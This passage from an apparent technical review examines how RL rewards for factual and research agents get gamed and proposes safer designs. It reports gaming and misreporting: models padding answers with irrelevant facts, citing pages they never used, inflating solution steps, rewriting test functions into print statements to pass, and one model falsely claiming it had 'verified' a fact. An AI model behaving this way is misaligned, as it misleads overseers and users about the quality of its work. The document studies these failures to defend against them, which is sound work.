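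An answer with one correct fact has the same precision as an answer with fifty, so a model can raise its precision by stating only the fact it is surest of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that optimizing for factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. In their preparatory training, the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. This raised its average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

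Rewarding detail as well as precision removes the advantage of short answers, but a model can earn the reward with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it hardly addressed the question.

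The final reward therefore has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the original model is also the judge. It writes its own answer and compares the two. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

If μ is 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as a ten-point increase in precision. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward if λ is 0.1, but only 0.007 if λ is 0.01.

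### What each term changed

The team trained the model with different combinations of the terms, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The table shows averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not the judge used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
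|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, the precision reward didn't reduce detail. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps because the formula divides by the number of claims plus 1. The team added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with one correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with ten correct claims scores 0.91. The model still lost more than half of the comparisons, and the team suspects that some of its facts were less relevant to the question.

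Adding the reward for detail made this worse. The answers contained more general statements that were correct but barely relevant to the question. Such statements are rarely wrong, so precision also rose. This model scored best in the table on the factual measures but had the lowest win rate. Similarly, the summariser trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE score and the worst human ratings.

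The precision term discouraged false claims but left room for omissions. The reward for detail discouraged those, but it encouraged padding. The comparison term limited both problems because the judge considers the whole answer, so the model can lose the comparison over an omission or an irrelevant paragraph even if the designer didn't anticipate it. This worked only while the other terms were weak enough. With λ at 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

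The team chose the version with precision and relevance as its main model, so the best-known results come from a reward without the detail term. That model's hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The average answer still contained about 11 unsupported claims, half as many as before. The team reports one result for each reward, so differences of a point or two between versions could be noise.

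In one example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model stated that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year, a figure the researchers mark as invented. The trained model usefully left out the figure and wrote only that the department was one of the busiest in the city. But in its reasoning before the answer, it described the hospital's address as probably correct "as I've verified it before", although it had no means of verifying anything.

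### How independent the test was

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used their faster version of VeriScore in training and the original in testing. The two versions use different language models to extract and check claims. For testing, they also replaced the Llama judge with GPT-4o. These changes guard against tricks that work on only one model. They describe the change of VeriScore version as partial evidence that the trained model hadn't simply adapted to one VeriScore judge.

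However, both versions count any claim that the search results support, even if it is obvious or irrelevant, so a model that pads its answers with easy facts will score well on both. Only the win rate can reveal the padding, so it is the more independent check for the model versions trained without the relevance term. It is less independent for the main model, because training rewarded a similar comparison, though with a weaker judge.

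The win rate also has a weakness, because the judge often prefers answers with more errors. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, to those of a comparable model without such training in 68.0% of cases. Yet QwQ-32B's precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for the other model. Rewarding only the win rate could therefore produce a model that writes appealing answers with more false claims. The win rate is useful in this reward because the precision term penalizes those claims.

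The average also hides differences between the test sets. On the hard questions in the Factory set, the main model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but it won only 47.1% of the comparisons. The model couldn't look anything up, so the additional claims came from what it had learned in training. Some may have been background facts, as in the Leon Wildes answer.

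The team did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost about $800, and a sample that size would be enough to show whether padding was common.

### Truthfulness against coverage

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Baidu, shows the loss of detail more clearly. The team also trained models that answer from memory, but rewarded truthfulness and coverage separately. The truthfulness reward is the average of a small model's estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. For coverage, the team built a checklist for each question by sampling eight answers from the original model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removing duplicates and unimportant facts. The checklists for the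 14-billion-parameter model had about 11 facts per question. The checklist reward depends on how many of these facts an answer includes and whether it gets them right.

The table shows results for that model. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rates come from two other sets. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%, so it measures how detailed an answer is but not whether its claims are relevant.

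| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | none | none |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone reduced the number of supported claims per answer from about 21 to about 12, and the judge usually preferred the original model's answers. Rewarding the checklist alone slightly lowered precision, yet the judge overwhelmingly preferred the resulting answers. Some of that preference may have other causes, because the original model had not been trained as an assistant and every reward also included small terms for general quality, format and length.

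A checklist is harder to satisfy with padding than a count of supported claims, because general facts about immigration law wouldn't be on the list for Leon Wildes. But the list contains only facts that the original model stated in one of its eight answers, so the model gets no credit for coverage if it recalls an important fact that isn't there. A research agent should find facts it doesn't already know, so its developer would have to build the list from other sources.

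### Citing a page without using it

These studies can't show whether a reward teaches a model to use evidence, because their models had none to use. *PoU* (Proof-of-Use; Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do search. It describes a failure called tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes valid tool calls to earn reward but doesn't use what it retrieves. For example, an agent searches for Utzon, ignores the results, answers "2003" from memory and cites one of the pages. An outcome reward gives this agent full credit. TRACE's grounding term does too if the cited page contains the year, because the entailment model compares the claim with the page and doesn't check how the agent arrived at the claim.

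To demonstrate the failure, the team replaced a tool call's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, a search agent trained on rewards for correct answers and valid formatting, continued as if it had found the information. The team calls this typical of the agent but gives no rate, so it is unclear how often the agent's answers ignored the evidence.

In their own method, the agent must begin its reasoning after each tool call by saying whether the results were helpful. If they were, it must also list the results it relies on. The citation reward is 1 for a step that follows these rules and cites results that exist, and −1 otherwise. This checks only the form, since an agent could earn the reward by citing any result on the list.

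A second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The software picks one step in the run and replaces the cited results with text on an unrelated topic. It then compares the probability of a "helpful" verdict before the swap, q, with the probability after it, q′. The reward is

q − q′.

If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.15, the agent's reward is 0.80. If the agent would have called any results helpful, the probability hardly changes and the reward is almost zero. When the original verdict was "not helpful", the software instead inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

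The last part of the reward scores the final answer for correctness and for how well the cited evidence supports it. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts from support to correctness. The total reward is the average of the three parts.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with a version of DeepResearcher they had retrained with the same tools. On seven question sets, a judge model's accuracy scores were 4.2 to 10.6 points higher for the Proof-of-Use agent. F1 gains were smaller, at 0.6 to 7.6 points. The retrained DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, so it rarely opened a page. The Proof-of-Use agent divided its calls more evenly among the tools.

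These results show that rewards for grounding needn't reduce accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of the dependence test. The Proof-of-Use agent was first trained to imitate runs by GPT-5. Imitation alone gave much lower scores (45.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.2 after reinforcement learning), but it may have made the later training more effective. Running the dependence test at two steps per run instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. Without the score for how well the evidence supports the answer, training often collapsed.

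Higher accuracy and more varied tool use also don't show that the answers depend on the evidence. The swap changes the verdict's probability, but the software doesn't check whether it would also change the final answer. An agent could correctly recognise the prize's page on Utzon as helpful and still answer "2003" from memory. Because the replacement text is about an unrelated subject, the agent can also pass by recognising the topic, without reading closely enough to find the year.

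The reward for the inserted passage could even make the agent easier to mislead with pages like those that TRACE plants as traps. The passage has to look relevant but needn't be true, and the agent gets more reward if it becomes more confident that the passage is helpful.

A more direct test would replace "2003" with "2001" on every page the agent retrieves and check whether the answer changes. But an agent that still answers "2003" may have read the pages and rejected the false date because it already knew the correct one. The test is clearer with facts the agent can learn only from the pages, such as the prizes of an invented architect.

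## Reward designs that make gaming harder

An agent can exploit every term in the TRACE utility to raise its score without doing better research. A developer can fix some of these flaws in the terms themselves, and can make the rest less rewarding to exploit by changing how the terms combine, how much each can contribute to the score, and how the training program converts them into advantages.

### Sums and gates

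Adding the terms is the simplest way to combine them, but it rewards good process even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the reward is correctness plus process quality, each between 0 and 1. An agent that is right half the time with a process quality of 0.9 receives an average reward of 1.4, while one that is right 80% of the time with a process quality of 0.5 receives only 1.3.

Verma ran into this problem with a small search agent. A linear version of his five-part reward collapsed through reward hacking, and he replaced it with a correctness gate. In one run in his book, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, he recommends checking each part of the reward separately and auditing the agent's behaviour. His gate uses SiLU, a smooth function, instead of an abrupt switch. A smooth gate can give partly correct answers some of the process credit, which helps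 early in training but leaves a little room for the original reward hacking.

In Verma's experiments, training only on word overlap with the reference answer collapsed, while training on the multi-part reward did not. Without behavioural rewards, the agent spammed tool calls. Verma did not conclude that process terms should be removed. These results come from one practitioner using one or a few GPUs, and he sorts his own reward findings into proven, partial and still open. One of his rankings also changed when he enlarged the test from 36 questions to 500.

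Gates are useful inside a process term too. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to call tools and scored each call for the tool's name (0.4), the names of its arguments (0.3) and their values (0.3). Suppose the reference call asks a weather tool about Oslo on Friday, and the agent sends the same arguments to a calendar tool. A plain sum would give this useless call 0.6. The gated reward gives no credit for arguments unless the tool is right, and none for values unless the argument names are right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the gated reward reached 72.19% accuracy on the tool-use benchmark API-Bank, compared with 65.33% for an additive reward and 64.82% for a pass-or-fail reward.

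The gate doesn't stop an agent from guessing with extra calls. The program matches each reference call with the best unused call to the same tool and doesn't penalize the rest, so an agent could call the weather tool with five different dates and get full credit for the one that fits. Deducting points for calls beyond a limit, as Abdelaziz and colleagues did, would reduce the gain from guessing.

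A gate on the final answer, like TRACE's, gives no training signal when every attempt fails, and it doesn't limit how much accuracy an agent can give up for a higher process score.

### Limiting what process can earn

A developer can prevent most of that trade by making the process term a small part of the reward for a correct answer:

R = correctness × (0.9 + 0.1 × process quality).

A correct answer now earns between 0.9 and 1, so an agent that is right 80% of the time earns at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, even with the worst possible process. If its accuracy fell below 72%, it would earn less than 0.72 on average, even with a perfect process. Gaming the process term therefore can't increase the agent's reward if it lowers accuracy that far.

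The TRACE utility scored an agent that takes ten actions and is right 80% of the time slightly below one that takes two actions and is right 60% of the time. If process quality is the square root of TRACE's efficiency, this reward gives the more accurate agent 0.77 and the other 0.59.

The weight sets how much accuracy an agent can trade for process quality. At 0.1, raising process quality from 0.5 to 0.6 makes up for losing about 1% of correct answers, or 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for an agent that is right 80% of the time. A developer can set the weight by asking how many correct answers users would give up for cheaper or better-documented runs. Limiting this trade protects only accuracy. An agent can still game the process term for the last 0.1 of the reward, and its citations may get worse as it does.

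### How normalisation removes the limit

The limit applies to the average reward, but GRPO trains on advantages, which are divided by the group's standard deviation, and this removes the reward's scale. When every attempt in a group is correct, the weight of 0.1 cancels out, and the advantages are the same as if process quality were the only reward.

This can make training prefer the behaviour with the lower average reward. Suppose two attempts in a group of four are careful. They are always right and have a process quality of 0.5. The other two take a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and has a process quality of 1. The careful attempts earn 0.95 on average and the shortcuts 0.90. The table shows what GRPO does with such a group.

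| Result of the two shortcuts | Probability | Average advantage of the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | +1.00 |
| One right | 18% | −0.54 |
| Both wrong | 1% | −1.00 |
| Average over all cases | | +0.70 |

Training reinforces the shortcut because it scores above average in the many groups where it gives the right answer, and normalisation makes that advantage as large as the one a right answer has over a wrong one. In groups of this kind, the shortcut would have a positive average advantage if it were right more than about 63% of the time. As it spreads, more groups contain errors and the outcome reward starts to discourage it, but by then the agent has learned to be less careful.

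Under Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, the shortcuts have an average advantage of −0.025, so training favours the careful attempts, as the designer intended. The fix is weaker when nearly every group contains only correct attempts, because Adam, the usual optimiser, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. When recent gradients are all small, Adam can enlarge their effect again.

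Setting a minimum for the standard deviation is a milder change. With a minimum of 0.1, the shortcuts' average advantage falls from 0.70 to 0.10, which still favours them slightly.

GDPO, another variant, normalises each term separately, then adds the results with fixed weights. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for process, and no gate on the process term, the shortcuts' average advantage is about −0.01. The weight keeps its effect in every group, but noise can still do harm because GDPO scales tiny differences in process quality up to the size of large ones before applying the weight. The evidence on separate normalisation is mixed. It beat merging the rewards in the WebShop experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues, but Verma reports that GDPO failed in his runs.

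### Adding up step scores

Rewarding single steps raises another problem, because the agent controls how many steps it takes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade each step of a mathematics solution, then used its grades to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried several ways of turning the grades into a reward.

One version combined the grader's overall verdict with the share of steps it marked as correct:

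R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × correct steps / all steps.

A four-step solution with one wrong step earns 0.3 from the second part of the reward. If the model adds 16 trivial correct steps, such as restating the problem, the share of correct steps rises from 3/4 to 19/20 and the second part increases to 0.38. Averaging led to this kind of step inflation.

Another version divided each step's grade, +1 or −1, by the number of steps in the solution. A fully correct solution therefore totalled 1 before normalisation, and padding it did not raise that total. However, the training program normalised each step against all the steps in the group before adding them up, which could penalise longer solutions. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step worth 1 and the other with four steps worth 0.25 each. The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The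 single step gets an advantage of +2, while the first step of the four-step solution gets −2, the sum of −0.5 for each of its four steps. Training with this reward led to single-step answers, which leave the grader little process to check.

The best results came from using only the grader's final yes-or-no verdict as the reward. The grader still examined the steps and explained its judgments, but the reward wasn't calculated from step scores. The reward was zero unless the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it, so a model couldn't hedge by giving several. Average accuracy on six test sets was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward that checked answers against known solutions. About two-thirds of that gain comes from three competition sets with about 100 problems in total, so it is less certain than the average suggests.

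Rahman and colleagues also tested a rule that uses step grades only to withhold credit. Correct steps in a good solution keep their positive advantage, wrong steps in a bad solution keep their negative advantage, and all other steps get zero. Adding steps therefore doesn't raise the solution's score, but a model can still gain by making wrong steps look correct.

### Step rewards that cancel out

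In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of step reward that an agent can't collect by padding. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for how promising the current state is. Ignoring discounting, each step earns the change in potential:

Fₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

When these rewards are added up over a run, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain:

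F₀ + F₁ + … + Fₙ₋₁ = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential of every finished run to 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a question. Useful steps earn a reward right away, but shaping gives no behaviour an advantage in total reward, so the best policy stays the same.

TRACE's information gain almost has this form. If the potential is the highest similarity to the true answer so far, each gain is the change in potential. In the ten-action Utzon run, the gains were 0.30, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.80, the highest similarity the agent reached. Splitting one discovery into ten small ones would not change the total. To make the gains harmless as a reward, the developer would also have to deduct the 0.80 at the end. Otherwise the agent could still raise its reward by putting a guessed "2003" into its queries to retrieve more similar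 text.

Shaping speeds up learning in methods that credit an action mainly with what happens soon afterwards. It has no effect on GRPO with one total per attempt, because it adds the same constant to every total and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping is no longer harmless if the training program normalises each step separately, since the total then depends on the number of steps again.

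Shaping is safe because it doesn't change the difference between two runs' total rewards, but this also means it can't favor shorter runs. If a user prefers a four-action run to an equally good ten-action run, the two should have different totals, and shaping leaves them equal. The reward itself should therefore include a penalty for longer runs, with a limit on the penalty's weight.

### Penalties without bonuses

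Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents for programming and command-line tasks with rewards at three levels. The agent first writes a plan, and the software divides the run into stages based on it. A solved task earns +1 and a failed one −1. Programs check whether the agent reached the goal of each stage where they can, and a judge model assesses the rest. Each step then earns one of these rewards:

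| Result | Stage goal reached | Stage goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The judge model is the weak point. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can get the judge to count several runs of the same test command as attempts. The team therefore added rules that check individual tool calls and flag repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A flagged step gets a reward of at most −1, even in a solved task, while an unflagged step gets no bonus. An agent can only avoid the penalty and can't use these rules to gain reward, as it could with a bonus for every useful-looking call.

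An agent can evade the rules by changing a pointless command slightly each time, because they cover only known patterns. False alarms are also harmful. Suppose 19 steps in a stage's comparison group each earn 1.5 and one flagged step earns −1. After normalisation, the flagged step has an advantage of −4.36 and the others have +0.23. If the agent was only checking again whether a slow program had finished, training would strongly discourage sensible behaviour.

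The team used the stage and tool-call rewards only when no attempt at a task succeeded or when at least 75% did, because the outcome is a less stable guide in those cases. Otherwise, the agent learned from the outcome alone. This gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails, and it keeps process rewards from competing with the outcome reward where success is most informative. But it also means that no process penalties apply when the agent learns from the outcome alone, so a successful attempt full of pointless commands gets full credit.

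Normalisation weakens the limits here too. When every attempt fails and half of the steps in a stage reach the stage's goal, the rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 become advantages of +1 and −1. If every attempt succeeds instead, the rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 also become +1 and −1. When no steps are flagged, the smaller weight on the stage reward therefore matters only in groups with some failures and at least 75% successes.

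The larger of the two trained models, with 27 billion parameters, solved 77.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1. Across three benchmarks, the two models beat their base models by an average of 9.89%. This gain is for the whole method, including the planning stage and the comparison of steps within stages, so it doesn't show how much the penalty rules contributed.

### Staying close to the starting model

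Another way to limit gaming is to limit how far training can move the agent, either with a KL penalty or by stopping early, which Gao and colleagues found to be equivalent in their experiments. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how common a trick is before training. If training fully optimises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, and a trick always earns the same amount more than honest work, the odds of using it become

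final odds = starting odds × exp(extra reward / β).

If the trick earns 0.5 more and β is 0.1, the odds of using it rise by a factor of about 148. A starting model that used the trick in 0.1% of attempts ends up using it in 13%, and one that started at 1% ends up at 60%. Limiting the process terms makes the penalty much more effective. When the trick can earn only 0.1 more, its frequency rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

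A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't remove a habit that the model already has, so the starting model's training data matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) examines this with number puzzles in which a model can tamper with the code that checks its answer. When the examples that a model first learned to imitate contained even small amounts of cheating, reinforcement learning later amplified it, and the cheating carried over to other programming tasks.

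The same penalty also holds back improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) points out that practical defences usually keep the agent near a known safe reference, which is in tension with learning something better. For instance, if Xie and colleagues had held their agent close to the original Qwen3-30B during training, it would have stayed as poor at searching as that model.

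Developers can also base the reward on human demonstrations. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a second model learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the trained model's output, and the trained model earns reward for output that resembles the demonstrations. The researchers tested this on Countdown-Code, using demonstrations that contained cheating in 10% of cases. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero, while accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained on the true reward. The researchers suspect that once cheating became common, the second model learned to associate it with the trained model and stopped rewarding it. They don't claim that the method always prevents hacking. For research agents, a developer would need demonstrations of good searching, and an agent could still learn to imitate how these look without searching well.

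### Tasks the agent can solve honestly

An agent has more reason to cheat when honest work rarely earns any reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) showed this by training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program that ran earned 0.5 points, and one that passed all tests earned 3 more. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to.

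Both models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but their new tests usually contained checks that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, they turned to solving the problems. They seldom succeeded, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. This soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

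With easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. This is better evidence than the change of difficulty, because the problems stayed the same while the honest reward became scarcer.

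Wu and Tang acknowledge that the direct fix in this case is to remove write access to the tests. A research agent's shortcuts are harder to block. If the agent gets a question right in 2% of attempts by researching and 5% by guessing, an outcome reward trains it to guess. A gated process score does the same unless it ranks the guess far enough below the researched answer.

A developer needs questions that the agent answers correctly only some of the time, because if the questions are so easy that every attempt in a group succeeds, only the process terms distinguish the attempts. Which questions are suitable changes as the agent improves. In *MATCH*, the training program updates the difficulty of each task from the model's recent rewards and picks tasks near the current average, plus some harder ones. Without this selection, accuracy on API-Bank fell from 72.19% to 66.67%.

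Wu and Tang also tried to detect cheating from the models' internal activity. They compared the activity produced by sentences about shortcuts with that produced by similar sentences without them, and used the difference to score each attempt for cheating. A random cheating attempt scored higher than a random non-cheating attempt 97% of the time. During training, they lowered the reward of attempts that scored above the average for their task. They did this before normalising the rewards, so the mean and spread included the deductions. But if every attempt at a task cheats in much the same way, the scores are nearly equal and the penalty almost disappears.

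### Checking whether a step mattered

A search can look useful without affecting the answer. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly. Their software saves the state of the tools before an action and later restores it twice, once to run the agent's action and once to run an alternative. The same agent finishes both runs, and the difference between the two final scores is a noisy measure of the action's value.

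Suppose the agent has found Utzon's name and searches for his prize. If the alternative is another search for the building's architect, the branch with the prize search may end with a correct answer and the other without one, which gives the prize search a credit of 1. A search added only for show doesn't affect the result, so on average it gets no credit against an alternative that also has no effect. The software picks the alternative independently of the agent's action, because a comparison that changed with the action could push training in the wrong direction.

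Repeating every action would cost too much. A predictor therefore estimates the credit of each action, and the software checks a random selection. If d is the prediction, D the measured difference and q the probability of being selected, a checked action gets

d + (D − d) / q,

and an unchecked one gets d. These corrections make the credit right on average even when the predictor is biased, though a rarely selected action can get a very large correction.

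The final score is 1 only if the agent gives the right answer and names exactly the passages that support it, so an agent can't earn it by citing every passage. With the same number of generated tokens for each method, a 7-billion-parameter agent did this on 56.71% of HotpotQA questions and 36.82% of MuSiQue questions, averaged over eight seeds. GRPO reached 49.30% and 29.50%. A baseline that used the same repeated runs but didn't correct its predictions in this way reached 52.52% and 32.96%.

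Meng and colleagues then changed the evidence to see whether the answers depended on it. In one example, a passage named the founder of an invented museum and another gave her birthplace. When they removed the second passage, the baseline still gave her birthplace and cited the remaining passage, while their agent answered that the evidence didn't include it. Across four kinds of edits that changed the meaning of the evidence, their agent responded correctly in 69.36% of cases and the baseline in 63.78%. Training didn't include these edits, so the test is a held-out measure of the behaviour that grounding terms are meant to reward.

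The method needs questions with known supporting passages and tools that software can reset, which rules out much of the live web. It also needs an accurate verifier. When the researchers made 20% of the verifier's labels wrong, the method's lead on MuSiQue almost disappeared (30.21% compared with 30.09%).

An earlier version of the paper reported that validity checks in a method called CVT-RL reduced reward hacking from 7.2% to 3.9%. It supported this result with a human audit, which can reveal errors in an automatic count, and a test of whether an agent could evade the checks. The current version is built around the replay method, and its main text no longer contains these figures. Even if they are accurate, more than half of the hacking remained.

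### A safer version of the TRACE reward

These designs suggest a different way to use TRACE's parts as a reward:

R = A × V × (0.9 + 0.05C + 0.05G).

A is correctness, as before, but a simple program should check short answers such as "2003" so that a judge model is needed only for answers that can be worded in many ways. V is a validity check that doesn't need a judge model. It is 1 if the answer cites at least one page, the agent opened every cited page before answering, according to the log, and the answer appears on one of those pages. Otherwise it is 0, so an answer from memory that cites an unopened page gets no reward.

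C covers economy. With n as the number of actions and B as a budget for the question,

C = min(1, max(0, 2 − n/B)).

A run within the action budget gets full marks, so the agent gains nothing by dropping its last search. A run that takes twice the budgeted number of actions gets no marks. The budget should be the median number of actions in successful runs that included research, since the shortest success may be a lucky guess. An identical repeated query counts as two actions, so the rule against repetition can only lower the agent's reward.

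G replaces the geometric mean of claim probabilities. The stored answer lists N points that a good answer must contain. If the agent states K of them with support and makes X unsupported claims anywhere in its answer,

G = K / (N + X).

Suppose an answer should contain ten points, and the agent states all ten but supports only nine. It gets 9/11, or 0.82. Deleting the unsupported point raises this to 0.90, and finding evidence for it raises it to 1. TRACE gave a slightly higher reward for the deletion. Trivial supported claims no longer raise the score, because they aren't among the ten points.

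The developer drops the robustness term and instead puts misleading pages into the search results of every attempt. The original robustness score can then serve as a held-out measure.

The table compares the two scores on the Utzon question, with a budget of ten actions and a TRACE cost of 1 per action. The required points are the architect and the year. A claim counts as supported if its entailment probability is at least 0.5.

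| Run | TRACE utility | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, with a check of a second source | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The same run without that check | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Four actions, perfect evidence | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The ten-action run stretched to 20 actions | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Answer from memory, citing an unopened page | 0.71 | 0 |

The training program should not divide by the standard deviation, so that the limit on process holds. The developer should also choose questions that the agent sometimes gets right, and replace them as it improves. If the agent reliably succeeds and wastes little, it may be better to gradually reduce the process weight to zero.

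Nobody has tested this combination in training, and several tricks would still work. For example, the agent can guess "2003", open any page that contains the year and cite it. Even if the entailment model rejects both required claims, the run earns 0.95, only slightly less than honest research. A larger weight on G would increase the penalty for this, but also the reward for fooling the entailment model. Evidence edits like those of Meng and colleagues could reveal this behavior, as long as they aren't used in training.

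The agent can also save actions by reading much longer pages, because the budget doesn't count page length. It loses no reward for leaving out a true and important warning that isn't on the list of required points. If the correctness check accepts a wrong answer, the agent gets almost the full reward, provided it opened a page that contains the same mistake.
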